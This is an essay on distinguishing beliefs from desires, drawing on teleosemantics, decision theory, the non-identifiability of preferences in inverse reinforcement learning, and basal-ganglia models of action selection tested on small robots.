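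The theory behind these examples is a form of teleosemantics, which explains what a state represents by what it, or the mechanisms that produce and use it, have the function of doing. Marc Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if we add to the core of teleosemantics the claim that simple representations both describe and direct, it follows that all representations do. There would then be no purely descriptive beliefs or purely directive desires. If he is right, Millikan's theory of content cannot explain how beliefs and desires differ. Sloman's distinction would survive, because it depends on what changes a state and what the state goes on to do, which we can observe in a thermostat or a chick without a theory of what their states represent. But Sloman would then need some other account of what a state is for to deal with the stubborn businessman.

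### When separate preferences are worth their cost

If simple animals can manage with states that both describe the world and direct behaviour, we need a reason why any animal evolved separate ones. The philosopher Kim Sterelny gave an answer for beliefs in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). He started from *detection systems*, which link a cue in the environment directly to a response. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, identifies two features that distinguish belief-like states from these systems on Sterelny's account. One is *robust tracking*, meaning the state is sensitive to several aspects of the environment rather than a single cue. The other is *response breadth*, meaning the state can lead to a wider range of behaviour.

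Reed warblers show why robust tracking could be useful. Cuckoos lay eggs in the warblers' nests, and a cuckoo's egg can look very much like a warbler's own. A warbler that judged eggs by appearance alone would often make mistakes. It would do better if it were more likely to reject an egg when it had not yet laid any that season or had recently seen a cuckoo nearby.

Response breadth again raises the problem of selection, since a warbler that detects a nearby cuckoo could inspect its eggs, guard the nest or chase the intruder. Spurrett argues in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that the benefits of representing the world do not outweigh the resources it uses unless the organism can also prioritise among its possible activities. Natural selection would not favour an animal that accumulated knowledge without using it.

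Prioritising does not always require desires. Sterelny thought that most animals can do it by simpler means, because the internal signals about their needs should be reliable. Other animals may gain by deceiving them, as cuckoos gain by deceiving warblers, but the parts of a single animal share the same interests. An animal could therefore act on *drives*, such as hunger and thirst, in a fairly fixed order of priority.

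Sea slugs have a simple control mechanism of this kind. They eat almost anything and would otherwise eat their own eggs, but while laying they release a hormone that inhibits eating. Spurrett (2018) points out in *The Descent of Preferences* that the slug does not have to represent its eggs as a bad meal, because laying suppresses eating.

Spurrett nevertheless argues that many animals benefit from *preferences*, by which he means internal states that represent the value of possible actions or of situations the animal can detect. Unlike a desire in the everyday sense, a preference need not be conscious or represent a goal. It ranks the available actions in the present situation, so drinking, for example, ranks higher when the animal is short of water.

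He has two replies to Sterelny's claim about the internal environment. First, the parts of an animal do not always have the same interests. Even the genes in one individual can conflict, and a large enough animal contains other organisms that may gain by manipulating it. Second, honest internal signals can be hard to interpret. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugar. On the human face, cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the nose and four to one on the cheeks and chin, but the lips have almost no cold receptors. An animal must somehow combine these signals into one to decide whether to seek warmth. It may therefore need robust tracking for its own needs as well as for external threats such as cuckoos.

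A fixed order of priority also wastes opportunities. If a rat always put food before water, it would leave a pool to cross the maze for a crumb, even when it was very thirsty. Switching between modes, such as foraging and defending territory, and following simple rules within each may not solve this problem. Spurrett notes that a foraging animal still has to choose between patches of food, and that deciding when to change mode also means weighing what the animal would gain and lose.

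How much Spurrett and Sterelny still disagree depends on what a drive is. Spurrett concedes that if drives represent the strength of a need or of a tendency to behave in a certain way, they do roughly the same job as preferences in his account. He and Sterelny would then differ mainly over whether the order of priority is fixed.

*The benefits of rule following* instead counts an organism as drive-based if it reacts to the world with behavioural reflexes, and as desire-based if it consults explicit representations of what it ought to do. An organism might save resources by keeping its representations of needs separate from its information about the world. Suppose that an animal can recognise 20 kinds of situation and has 5 needs, and that the best response depends on both the situation and the most urgent need. If it linked each combination directly to a response, it could require as many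 as 20 × 5 = 100 links, and another need would add up to 20 more. With separate states, it requires 20 for situations and 5 for needs, and another need adds only one. However, it also requires a procedure that works out what to do from any pair of states, which is the kind of practical inference that Millikan's chicks do without. An animal with 3 situations and 2 needs would have at most 6 links, so such a procedure might well use more resources than it saved.

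Spurrett's conclusion is similarly conditional. He expects natural selection to favour preferences when the environment varies in ways that matter to the organism, and when the organism can do many things with different drawbacks and benefits. Producing and comparing values takes resources, and he accepts that no real organism completely and consistently represents the value of everything it could do.

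### Different roles in the same part

An animal can have separate belief-like and desire-like states without having them in separate parts of its brain. The psychologist Marc Jeannerod, whose work Millikan discusses, cited evidence that imagining a movement and performing it partly involve the same area of the brain. He suggested that a person who imagines a movement stays still because the brain inhibits the normal connections to the motor pathways. If so, the same brain activity can be part of imagining a movement while the inhibition lasts and help produce the movement once it ends.

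Experiments on eye movements have produced similar findings about preferences. Before an animal looks at one of two targets, the groups of neurons that help produce the two eye movements are active to different degrees. According to the research that Spurrett describes, their activity varies regularly with the relative returns on the two movements. The circuit that drives the eyes also carries information about what each movement is worth, so the brain does not need to retrieve values from a separate store before it engages the motor system.

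However, a single level of activity can combine facts and wants so that we can't tell them apart from the activity alone. Suppose the activity follows expected return, the chance of a reward multiplied by its size. A target with a 0.5 chance of 2 drops of juice and one with a 0.25 chance of 4 drops both have an expected return of 1 drop, so the activity would be the same for both. The activity for one target might also rise by the same amount whether the animal learned that juice was more likely there or became thirstier. To find out which had happened, we would have to look at what caused the change, or at what else in the animal changed with it.

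## Beliefs, utilities and the rule of choice

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, separates facts from wants by giving each its own set of numbers. *Probabilities* stand for how likely the agent takes the possible outcomes to be. *Utilities* stand for how much the outcomes matter to it, so that of two outcomes the agent prefers the one with the higher utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the standard theory has one further component, a norm for combining the two sets of numbers. Under this norm, the value of an act is its *expected utility*:

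EU(act) = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes the act might have, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities and u(x₁) to u(xₙ) are their utilities. For the rat at the junction, the formula gives:

- EU(left) = 0.8 × u(food) + 0.2 × u(nothing)
- EU(right) = 0.6 × u(water) + 0.4 × u(nothing)
- EU(stay) = u(nothing)

Suppose finding nothing is worth 0, and food and water are each worth 1. The left arm then scores 0.8 and the right arm scores 0.6. If the rat has just eaten, so that food is worth only 0.5, left scores 0.4 and right still scores 0.6. The ranking of the two arms has reversed, although the rat's beliefs have not changed. Left scores higher only when food is worth more than three quarters as much as water.

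A change of belief can have the same effect, just as warming a thermostat's sensor can have the same effect as turning down its knob. If food and water are both worth 1 but the rat learns that the left arm holds food only half the time, left scores 0.5 and right again has the higher score.

Now suppose that food, water and nothing all have the same utility, k. Left scores 0.8k + 0.2k = k, right scores 0.6k + 0.4k = k, and staying scores k. However much the rat knows about the maze, it cannot use that knowledge to rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses people who are indifferent between all outcomes. Such a person might still think rain more likely than snow, but her preferences would not reveal it.

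### From scores to an act

Scores are as inert as the advice taker's conclusions, so a robot rat that has worked out 0.8, 0.6 and 0 still needs a choice rule and a part that carries it out. To take the maximum, a program goes through the acts one by one, keeps the highest score so far together with its act, and finally starts the act it has kept. (If two acts tie for the highest score, the rule also needs some way to break the tie.)

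Taking the maximum is only one possible rule. The robot could instead choose each act with probability proportional to its score. With scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, it would go left about 57 per cent of the time (0.8 ÷ 1.4) and right about 43 per cent. It would earn about 0.71 per visit on average, compared with 0.8 if it always took the maximum. The proportional rule does worse in a maze that never changes, but the robot keeps visiting the right arm and so could discover that the supply there had improved.

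Rescaling the utilities also affects the two rules differently. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so expected utility theory treats two scales as equivalent if we can convert one to the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as we do with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we multiply the rat's utilities by 10 and add 5, food and water are worth 15, nothing is worth 5, and the scores become 13, 11 and 5. A robot that takes the maximum still goes left, but one that chooses in proportion to the scores now stays at the junction 17 per cent of the time, which it never did before.

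Researchers who model human choice often use a rule that avoids this problem with the zero point. They assume that people choose an act with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this pattern "noisily rational". Under this rule, with the original scores, the rat goes left 44 per cent of the time, goes right 36 per cent and stays put 20 per cent. Adding a constant to every score does not change these percentages, but if we multiply the scores by 10, the rat goes left 88 per cent of the time. The size of the utilities therefore affects how reliably an agent with this rule takes the better option.

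Agents can share all their probabilities and utilities and still disagree about which act scores highest. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses a woman who must act either nice or nasty towards her twin, while the twin makes the same choice. If both act nice, each gets 5. If both act nasty, each gets 1. If only one acts nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets 0. The twins think alike, so suppose the probability that they act the same way is 0.9. If the woman weights each outcome by how likely it is given her own act, acting nice scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and acting nasty scores 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6. But her act does not influence her twin's, and she gets more by acting nasty whatever her twin does, so a *causal* decision theorist ranks nasty first.

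Broome thinks the causal theorists may well be right about what to do. He defends the evidential score as a measure of which act would be better for the agent, since she would have reason to be pleased to learn that she was going to act nice. On his view, valuing an act highly is different from deciding to do it, though the two must connect in the end. The rule "take the maximum" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which score to maximize.

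### One set of preferences, two sets of beliefs

If agents do rank acts by expected utility, an observer might hope to infer their beliefs and utilities from their preferences. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, and the utilities are fixed except for their zero and unit. For example, if someone would rather bet on a coin landing heads than tails when the prize is the same, she presumably thinks heads is more likely.

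This inference assumes that the prize is worth the same to her however the coin lands, which Savage guaranteed with an axiom that philosophers call *state neutrality*. He also assumed that she could rank every assignment of outcomes to circumstances, including ones that nobody could bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an assignment that gives her a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

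The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did without such artificial options in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He gave a probability and a utility to each proposition, such as "I get the job", and let an agent prefer one proposition to another if she would rather it were true. If propositions A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

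U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms for this theory. As Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, explained, they guarantee that suitable probabilities and utilities exist, and a further theorem settles how far they are unique. Many pairs fit the same preferences. If we set the utility of a certainty, such as "I get the job or I don't", to 0, we can turn any pair P and U that fits into another pair that fits equally well:

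P′(A) = P(A) × [1 + c × U(A)]

U′(A) = a × U(A) ÷ [1 + c × U(A)]

The number *a* can be any positive number, and *c* can be any number that keeps 1 + c × U(A) above zero for every proposition. When *c* is positive, the change makes good news more probable but less valuable, and bad news less probable but worse. U′ rises whenever U rises, so the ranking of propositions stays the same.

Suppose a woman is waiting to hear about a job. She will get either an offer or a rejection, and we describe her as giving each a probability of 0.5, with a utility of 1 for the offer and −1 for the rejection. Setting *a* to 1 and *c* to ½ produces a second description.

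| News | Probability, first description | Utility, first description | Probability, second description | Utility, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Rejection | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Under both descriptions, her situation before the letter arrives has an expected utility of 0, because 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 and 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. She therefore prefers an offer to not knowing, and not knowing to a rejection. Both descriptions also rank intermediate propositions in the same position. Suppose she does not care about the weather, and that rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.5 whether she gets an offer or a rejection. The proposition "I get an offer and it rains, or I get a rejection" has a utility of −1/3 under the first description and −0.4 under the second, so under both it ranks between not knowing and a rejection.

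Yet the descriptions are of very different people. One woman thinks an offer and a rejection equally likely and cares equally about both. The other thinks an offer three times as likely as a rejection, but a rejection would be three times as bad for her as an offer would be good. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that rival sets of probabilities in this theory always differ in this way. They must rank some propositions differently by likelihood, not just assign different figures, because two sets that ranked all propositions the same way would be identical.

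If no proposition has a utility above 1 or below −1 for her, *c* can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Her preferences are then compatible with any probability of an offer strictly between 0 and 1. The only exception to this freedom is an agent whose utilities have no upper or lower limit. Any value of *c* other than 0 would then make some probability negative, so only one set of probabilities fits the agent's preferences.

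A bet could settle the matter only if we assumed state neutrality, so that £10 was worth the same to the woman after an offer as after a rejection. Suppose we ask whether she would rather have £10 if she gets an offer or £10 if she gets a rejection, and she doesn't mind which. Her answer seems to favour the description on which the two are equally likely, but it also fits the other description, on which £10 would mean much more to her after a rejection. State neutrality rules out that difference, but it is not obviously true of someone who has just failed to get a job.

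How much this matters depends on what the numbers stand for. Some decision theorists, including many contemporary economists, regard utility only as a convenient way of representing preferences. On that view there is no fact about which description is correct, but neither description explains what makes the woman act. Others hold that the numbers correspond to something real in her, such as the strength of a desire or a degree of belief. They can look for further evidence, for instance by asking her which piece of news she thinks is more likely. Her answer would be evidence about her beliefs that her preferences between propositions did not supply.

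### Planner and reward

Savage and Jeffrey both assumed that the agent ranks things by expected utility. An observer who does not know the agent's choice rule is in a worse position. Armstrong and Mindermann described this position with two mathematical functions. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each act in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a *policy*, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner covers everything between what the agent wants and what it does, including its mistakes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann were interested in *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer tries to infer what people want by watching what they do.

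They assumed that the observer already knows the agent's entire policy and how the environment works, and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Their theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it receives.

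Three of the splits are especially simple. Suppose that a hungry rat always goes left. We can describe it in any of these ways:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Reward for staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the act with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the act with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same construction works for any policy, however complicated or foolish. If we assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the agent perfectly maximises that reward. If we reverse the signs, it perfectly minimises the reward. We can also leave out rewards and treat the policy as fixed.

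Observers of behaviour also face milder ambiguities. They cannot recover the zero and unit of a reward function, but this is harmless because changing them does not alter the ranking. If an agent always acts optimally, observers can resolve some other uncertainties by watching it in more environments. That does not help here, because the observer already knows the whole policy. A wrong guess could also do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a would-be helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

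For the same reason, no amount of behaviour could establish the motive thesis. A fixed policy with no rewards fits any behaviour, including that of an animal with motives. Every split does contain a planner, as we would expect from the mechanism thesis, but Armstrong and Mindermann's definitions guarantee this, so it is not independent evidence for Sloman's claim.

### Whether the simplest split is the right one

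When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle, Occam's razor, does not eliminate the strange splits. They measure the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

The first half of the argument is a proof. The simplest split that fits a person's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function, and a short program can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three splits in the table, so each of them is at most a few lines longer than the simplest split. Likewise, if a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the rewards and have the planner reverse it back, which adds only a few symbols. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because in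 a contrived one a single symbol could stand for the split we regard as correct.

The second half is the conjecture that the split we would regard as correct is considerably more complex than the simplest one. It has to separate a person's aims from her biases, and the biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct split would have to specify how large such effects are in every situation. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and some people change their minds about it when they hear an argument. Many have tried to find a simple procedure for inferring people's aims from their behaviour, but nobody has succeeded.

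These considerations make it plausible that the correct split is complex, but that is not enough to establish the conjecture. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that produces it might use the person's real aims and her real methods of pursuing them. In that case, the strange splits would be slightly longer than the correct one, because a program would have to generate the behaviour from the correct split before it could build the strange ones. The conjecture could still be true, but the arguments for it do not exclude this possibility. A similar argument would count against using simplicity in physics, since one could put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and leave the laws empty, yet physicists seem to use simplicity successfully.

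The comparison with physics is imperfect because physicists can use simplicity to choose between theories that predict different things, whereas someone who knows a person's entire policy has nothing left to predict. Choosing the shortest program would also do little to rule out reversed signs. Suppose that each extra bit of program halves the probability we give to a split before seeing any evidence, and that reversing the signs adds three bits. The reversed split would then have an eighth of the probability of the original, and no observation could lower this ratio because both fit the behaviour perfectly. A helper that adopted the reversed split would work towards the opposite of what the person wants.

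Whether a reversed split is a real rival depends on what we use it for. A machine that minimises −R and one that maximises R bring about the same results, just as the advice taker behaves the same with "dread" in place of "want". If a desire is whatever tends to bring about its object, the two machines have the same desires, written in different notation. The sign matters when someone moves the reward function from one machine to another that uses it differently.

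Other splits differ in more than notation. Consider a man who intends to exercise every evening but watches television instead. Either he wants to exercise and is bad at doing what he wants, or he wants to watch television and is good at doing what he wants. The second description seems simpler, but many people in his position would insist on the first. Their insistence does not settle the question, because speech is also behaviour, and an observer needs a reason to treat it as an honest and accurate report.

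Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of simplicity. An agent with limited time cannot run a slow program, so a measure might count a program's running time as well as its length. That would still allow the fixed policy with no rewards, which runs about as fast as the policy itself, and the other two, which are nearly as fast with a suitable planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but one could use the maximiser in half of all situations and the fixed policy in the rest, then adjust the proportions to meet the requirement.

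### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate a way forward with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently. She has to call or fold, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose.

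Two short programs produce the same call. One estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Anyone who can read Alice's program can tell which of the two she is following, provided its labels mean what they appear to mean. A brain has no labels, so a scientist must work out what its states stand for before telling which program it follows.

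Interventions help with this if they act on the agent's parts and not only on its surroundings. Making Bob look nervous would only show more of Alice's policy, which the theorem assumes we already know. But if a robot rat stores probabilities and utilities separately and maximises expected utility, an engineer can lower the utility of food from 1 to 0.5 and leave the probability at 0.8. The robot now turns right, although its predictions about where the food is stay the same. If the robot instead follows a fixed list of responses, it has no such number to change, so looking inside distinguishes two machines that no outside observer could tell apart.

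When nobody can look inside the agent, the division has to come from an assumption. Economists who infer preferences from purchases assume that buyers choose rationally. This is often close enough, but people can fail to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as approximately rational, and they compare their result with Hume's view that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison is loose, because what a person wants is a fact about her, not a claim about what ought to be. But ordinary people rely on such assumptions too, and largely share them. Someone who watches a friend lose at chess assumes that the friend was trying to win and overlooked a move, although the same moves would fit equally well if the friend had been trying to lose and had played perfectly.

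## How one action is selected from several

Decision theory gives an agent a list of possible acts, a score for each and a rule for choosing one act from the scores. Selection in an animal's brain is less orderly. A rat's circuits for eating, drinking and escape can all be active at once, and they all send commands to the same legs and jaws. *The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) treats this as an example of a general *selection problem*, which arises whenever two or more systems compete for a restricted resource at the same time. In the rat, the resource is the final nerve pathways to the muscles, but it could also be memory or attention. A robot has the same problem when its target detector and threat detector both drive the same pair of wheels.

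Actions that use different muscles, such as walking and chewing gum, need not compete, so a brain may hold a separate competition for each group of muscles. But selections that make sense separately can combine badly, as when someone walks forwards while looking backwards. Redgrave and colleagues therefore think that an animal needs at least one higher level of selection. In their scheme, the highest level selects a general course of action, such as finding food. The next selects an action that serves it, such as walking to the dish, and the lowest selects which muscles contract. Each level limits the competition below it to options that serve what has already been selected.

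### What a selector has to do

Redgrave and colleagues derived their requirements from an imaginary animal that can only eat, drink or escape. Each activity has a *salience*, which is how strongly it competes to be selected. The salience of eating depends on external conditions, such as the smell of food, and internal ones, such as how much energy the animal has stored.

A shortage of energy and a shortage of water are different physical quantities, so the animal can compare them only if something converts both to a common scale of urgency. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia*, expressed the urgency of each action as a single number and showed that a selector can then choose an action by choosing among signals, without any information about food or water.

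The selector should also be decisive, so that an activity with a slight lead wins quickly and the others have no effect on the movement. If a rat's legs combined a command to go left at 60 per cent strength with a command to go right at 40 per cent, the rat would walk into the wall between the two arms of a maze.

A selector that always picks the largest bid can still work badly, because acting on a need reduces it. Suppose an animal's hunger is 0.60 and its thirst is 0.58, and each bout of eating or drinking lowers the matching need by 0.05. After one bout of eating, its hunger is 0.55. Thirst is now larger, so the animal drinks, which lowers its thirst to 0.53, and then it goes back to the food. Researchers call this repeated switching *dithering*. If the food and water are far apart, the animal spends most of its time walking between them.

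The usual remedy is persistence, which gives the current activity an advantage over the alternatives. For example, the selector might add 0.15 to the salience of whatever the animal is already doing.

| Bouts of eating so far | Hunger | Hunger plus bonus | Thirst | Next activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | no bonus yet | 0.58 | Eat |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.58 | Eat |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 | Eat |
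| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Eat |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.58 | Drink |

The animal now eats for four bouts before it goes to the water. The bonus then passes to drinking, and the animal drinks for seven bouts before it goes back to the food. In those eleven bouts it crosses between food and water once. Without the bonus it would have crossed ten times.

Persistence can be harmful, because an animal must also stop what it is doing when something urgent happens. If the smell of a cat gives escape a salience of 0.90, the animal flees even from its first mouthful, when hunger plus the bonus is at most 0.75. With a bonus of 0.40, the total would be 0.95 after one bout, and the animal would keep eating. Persistence can also keep an animal at an activity that is failing, such as trying to open a nut that will not crack. Redgrave and colleagues therefore require that a selection end when the activity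 succeeds or proves ineffective, as well as when a stronger competing activity interrupts it.

### Three designs

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots whose behaviours had a fixed order of priority. In his *subsumption architecture*, each layer links its own sensors to the motors and produces one kind of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering. A higher layer can replace a lower layer's output with its own, but a lower layer cannot interrupt a higher one. The robots react quickly, and the design works well when they have few goals. As layers are added, however, the designer has difficulty finding an order that suits every situation. A fixed order also wastes opportunities, just as a fixed ranking of hunger and thirst does.

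A second design has no fixed order. Each system inhibits every other, so the more active one becomes, the more it weakens its rivals and the less they can weaken it. Suppose the saliences are 0.60 for eating and 0.58 for drinking, and each system's activity is its salience minus some multiple of the other's activity, with a minimum of zero. If the multiple is 0.5, the two systems settle at about 0.41 and 0.37. The gap between them has doubled, but both still send commands to the muscles. If the multiple is 2 and both start from rest, eating gets ahead and settles at 0.60, while drinking falls to zero because 0.58 − 2 × 0.60 is negative.

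Strong mutual inhibition produces a clear winner without interference, but it also makes the winning action persist. Once eating is active at 0.60, drinking cannot start until its salience exceeds 1.20. That is too much persistence for an animal that may meet a cat, so the inhibition has to be strong enough to produce a clear winner but weak enough to let the animal switch actions.

In the third design, every system sends its bid to a central switch, which sends back a signal that either lets the system's commands through or blocks them. Redgrave and colleagues favour this design for systems that lie far apart in the brain, partly because it needs less wiring. With *n* competitors, mutual inhibition requires n(n − 1) connections and a switch requires 2n. For 10 competitors that is 90 connections against 20, and an eleventh adds 20 to the first network and 2 to the second. The two designs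 need the same number of connections for three competitors, and mutual inhibition needs fewer for two.

These figures exclude the wiring inside the switch. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that a central switch might use mutual inhibition inside, and so could need the same 90 connections, although they would be short. The switch would still need fewer long nerve fibres, which take up space and use energy. Their other argument for a switch is that evolution, or an engineer, can improve a separate selector without disturbing the parts used for seeing or moving. When selection arises from the same circuit that produces the movements, changing the movements may alter the selection too.

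In many nervous systems, selection is entangled with other functions. Redgrave and colleagues describe invertebrate circuits in which a small change in the input, or in the chemicals around the cells, switches the whole circuit from one rhythm of movement to another. Researchers cannot point to any component that does only the selecting. In such a circuit, as in the network of mutual inhibition, selection is an *emergent* property of the whole arrangement. The mechanism thesis allows for this because it requires something in the agent to select, but does not require a separate part for the job. If we cut the inhibitory links in the second design, the commands to eat and to drink both reach the muscles, which shows that the links were doing the selecting.

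### A switch in the vertebrate brain

The *basal ganglia* are connected structures deep in the brain, and their main parts appear to exist in all vertebrates. Scientists have linked them to movement, learning, memory, attention and pain relief. Redgrave and colleagues proposed that their core function is to act as a central switch, and that studies link them to so many functions because so many systems compete through them.

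The proposed switch works by removing a block. At rest, cells in the output structures of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the areas through which commands reach the muscles. The systems that command actions connect directly to those areas and also send signals to the *striatum*, the main input structure of the basal ganglia. If the signal for eating is the strongest, cells in the striatum silence the output cells that were blocking eating, so the command to eat can take effect. Meanwhile another structure, the *subthalamic nucleus*, broadly excites the output cells, which keeps the other commands blocked or blocks them more firmly.

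On this view, the basal ganglia release movements that other parts of the brain have put together. Experiments on rats support this. When researchers used a drug to silence the output cells, the rats turned towards anything that touched their whiskers and tried to bite it. They seemed unable to resist, and they did not get used to the touch. They coordinated their heads and mouths well, so the movement itself did not depend on signals from the basal ganglia. Rats that have lost most of the forebrain above the basal ganglia can still eat, groom and defend themselves, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these activities.

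These findings are good evidence that the basal ganglia hold back and release movements, but weaker evidence that they compare bids, since a gate controlled by another part of the brain would have similar effects when it failed. Redgrave and colleagues suggested that the overall level of firing in a group of cells might carry the salience, but they left it to later research to determine what the striatum extracts from its inputs. They also thought that much of the selection in vertebrates probably happens outside the basal ganglia.

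### Testing the circuit in a robot

Gurney and colleagues turned the proposal into a computer model with one channel for each competing action. A selection pathway chooses the action, and a control pathway regulates the selection. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (*A robot model of the basal ganglia*, 2006) tested whether the circuit could run a whole agent by connecting an extended version to a wheeled robot 6 centimetres across.

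The robot's task was modelled on how hungry rats behave in an unfamiliar box, where they keep to the walls at first and later fetch food from the middle. The robot moved around a walled arena 55 centimetres square, with small cylinders in place of food and two lit corners in place of nests. It had five possible actions: look for a wall, follow a wall, look for a cylinder, pick one up and put one down. Its "fear" value fell with time, and its "hunger" value rose until it delivered a cylinder to a lit corner.

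Each action's salience was a weighted sum of what the robot sensed and these two numbers. For a robot in clear contact with a wall, with an empty gripper and no cylinder in range, the sums come to:

- Look for a cylinder: 0.24 + 0.45 × hunger − 0.06 × fear
- Follow the wall: 0.23 + 0.21 × fear

When fear is at 0.9 and hunger at 0.2, following the wall has a higher salience than looking for a cylinder, about 0.42 to 0.28. When fear has fallen to 0.2 and hunger has risen to 0.8, looking for a cylinder has the higher salience, about 0.59 to 0.27.

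About seven times a second, the model used the saliences to set a gate for each action anywhere from closed to fully open. A half-open gate halved the strength of that action's command. If several gates were open, the robot added their commands together, so a poor selection would show up as slow or muddled movement.

In five trials of 300 seconds, the model opened one gate fully and kept the others shut on 84.4 per cent of time-steps. On 9.7 per cent it opened gates only partly, and on 5.9 per cent it selected no action, often because fear and hunger were both low. The robot usually followed a wall, fetched a cylinder and delivered it to a corner. On 10.1 per cent of time-steps it continued with one action even though another had higher salience.

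This persistence came partly from the circuit and partly from the actions themselves. To pick up a cylinder, the robot had to back away and lower its arm, and it could no longer detect the cylinder while doing so. The salience of picking up would have dropped sharply halfway through the movement. Prescott and colleagues prevented this by having an unfinished action send a "busy signal" that raised its own salience.

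Prescott and colleagues then added 0.4 to every salience on every time-step. This did not change which salience was largest, so a rule that selected the largest would have behaved exactly as before. The model behaved differently, and the robot never delivered a cylinder in five trials of 120 seconds. It approached a cylinder, backed away, lost sight of it and started looking again, beginning each of these two actions more than 14 times per trial. They compared this breakdown with the behaviour of animals in conflict situations. The comparison supports the model if real animals fail for the same reason, but the robot experiment alone cannot show whether they do.

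The robot also had help that no animal gets, because Prescott and colleagues set the weights by hand and adjusted them while watching the robot, until it selected suitable actions. Their results show that a circuit with this wiring can select well for a whole agent if it receives sensible saliences, but they don't explain how an animal comes to have them.

### Too little dopamine and too much

Dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells release, changes how strongly the striatum responds to its inputs. In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024), Prescott, Montes González and colleagues varied the steady background level of dopamine, represented by a single number, in the same kind of robot. Raising this level strengthened the inputs to the cells that release actions and weakened the inputs to the cells that help block them.

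The robot completed 90 trials of 120 seconds, five at each of 18 levels from 0.03 to 0.46. A trial counted as a success if the robot found and followed a wall early on and later delivered a cylinder. It succeeded in all 30 trials at the six levels from 0.20 to 0.28, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. It failed every trial at 0.12 and below, and every trial at 0.46. Most of the other levels produced a mixture of successes and failures.

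At low levels, the gates opened only partly and the robot moved slowly. At 0.03 it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial in spite of having enough simulated hunger or fear to act, compared with 2 seconds at the intermediate levels. Its sensors and its action systems worked as before, and each system went on computing the right command. This is a clear example of an agent that has the information it needs and hardly acts, because we can see that the only thing the experimenters changed was the selector. (Whether something similar happens in people who lose dopamine is a question for the evidence from patients.)

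At high dopamine levels, losing actions interfered with the winning action's movements. For example, while the robot was following a wall, a faint command to look for cylinders pulled it off course. It lost contact with the wall, the salience of wall-following dropped, and it switched to looking for cylinders early. To check that the interference was responsible, Prescott and colleagues ran another 90 trials in which only the winning action could affect the motors. At high dopamine levels in these trials, the robot followed the wall for 45 seconds on average before switching, compared with 32 seconds when losing actions could interfere. At the two highest levels that still produced some successes, interference raised the number of separate bouts of activity in a successful trial from about 9 to 21, when 7 would have been enough.

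The same selector can also succeed or fail depending on how strongly the agent's needs drive it. At a low level of 0.15, the robot did better when it found its first cylinder late, because by then it was hungrier and the bid to pick the cylinder up was stronger. At levels of 0.40 and 0.43, it did better when it found a cylinder early, before strong bids began to interfere with one another.

### Selecting and specifying together

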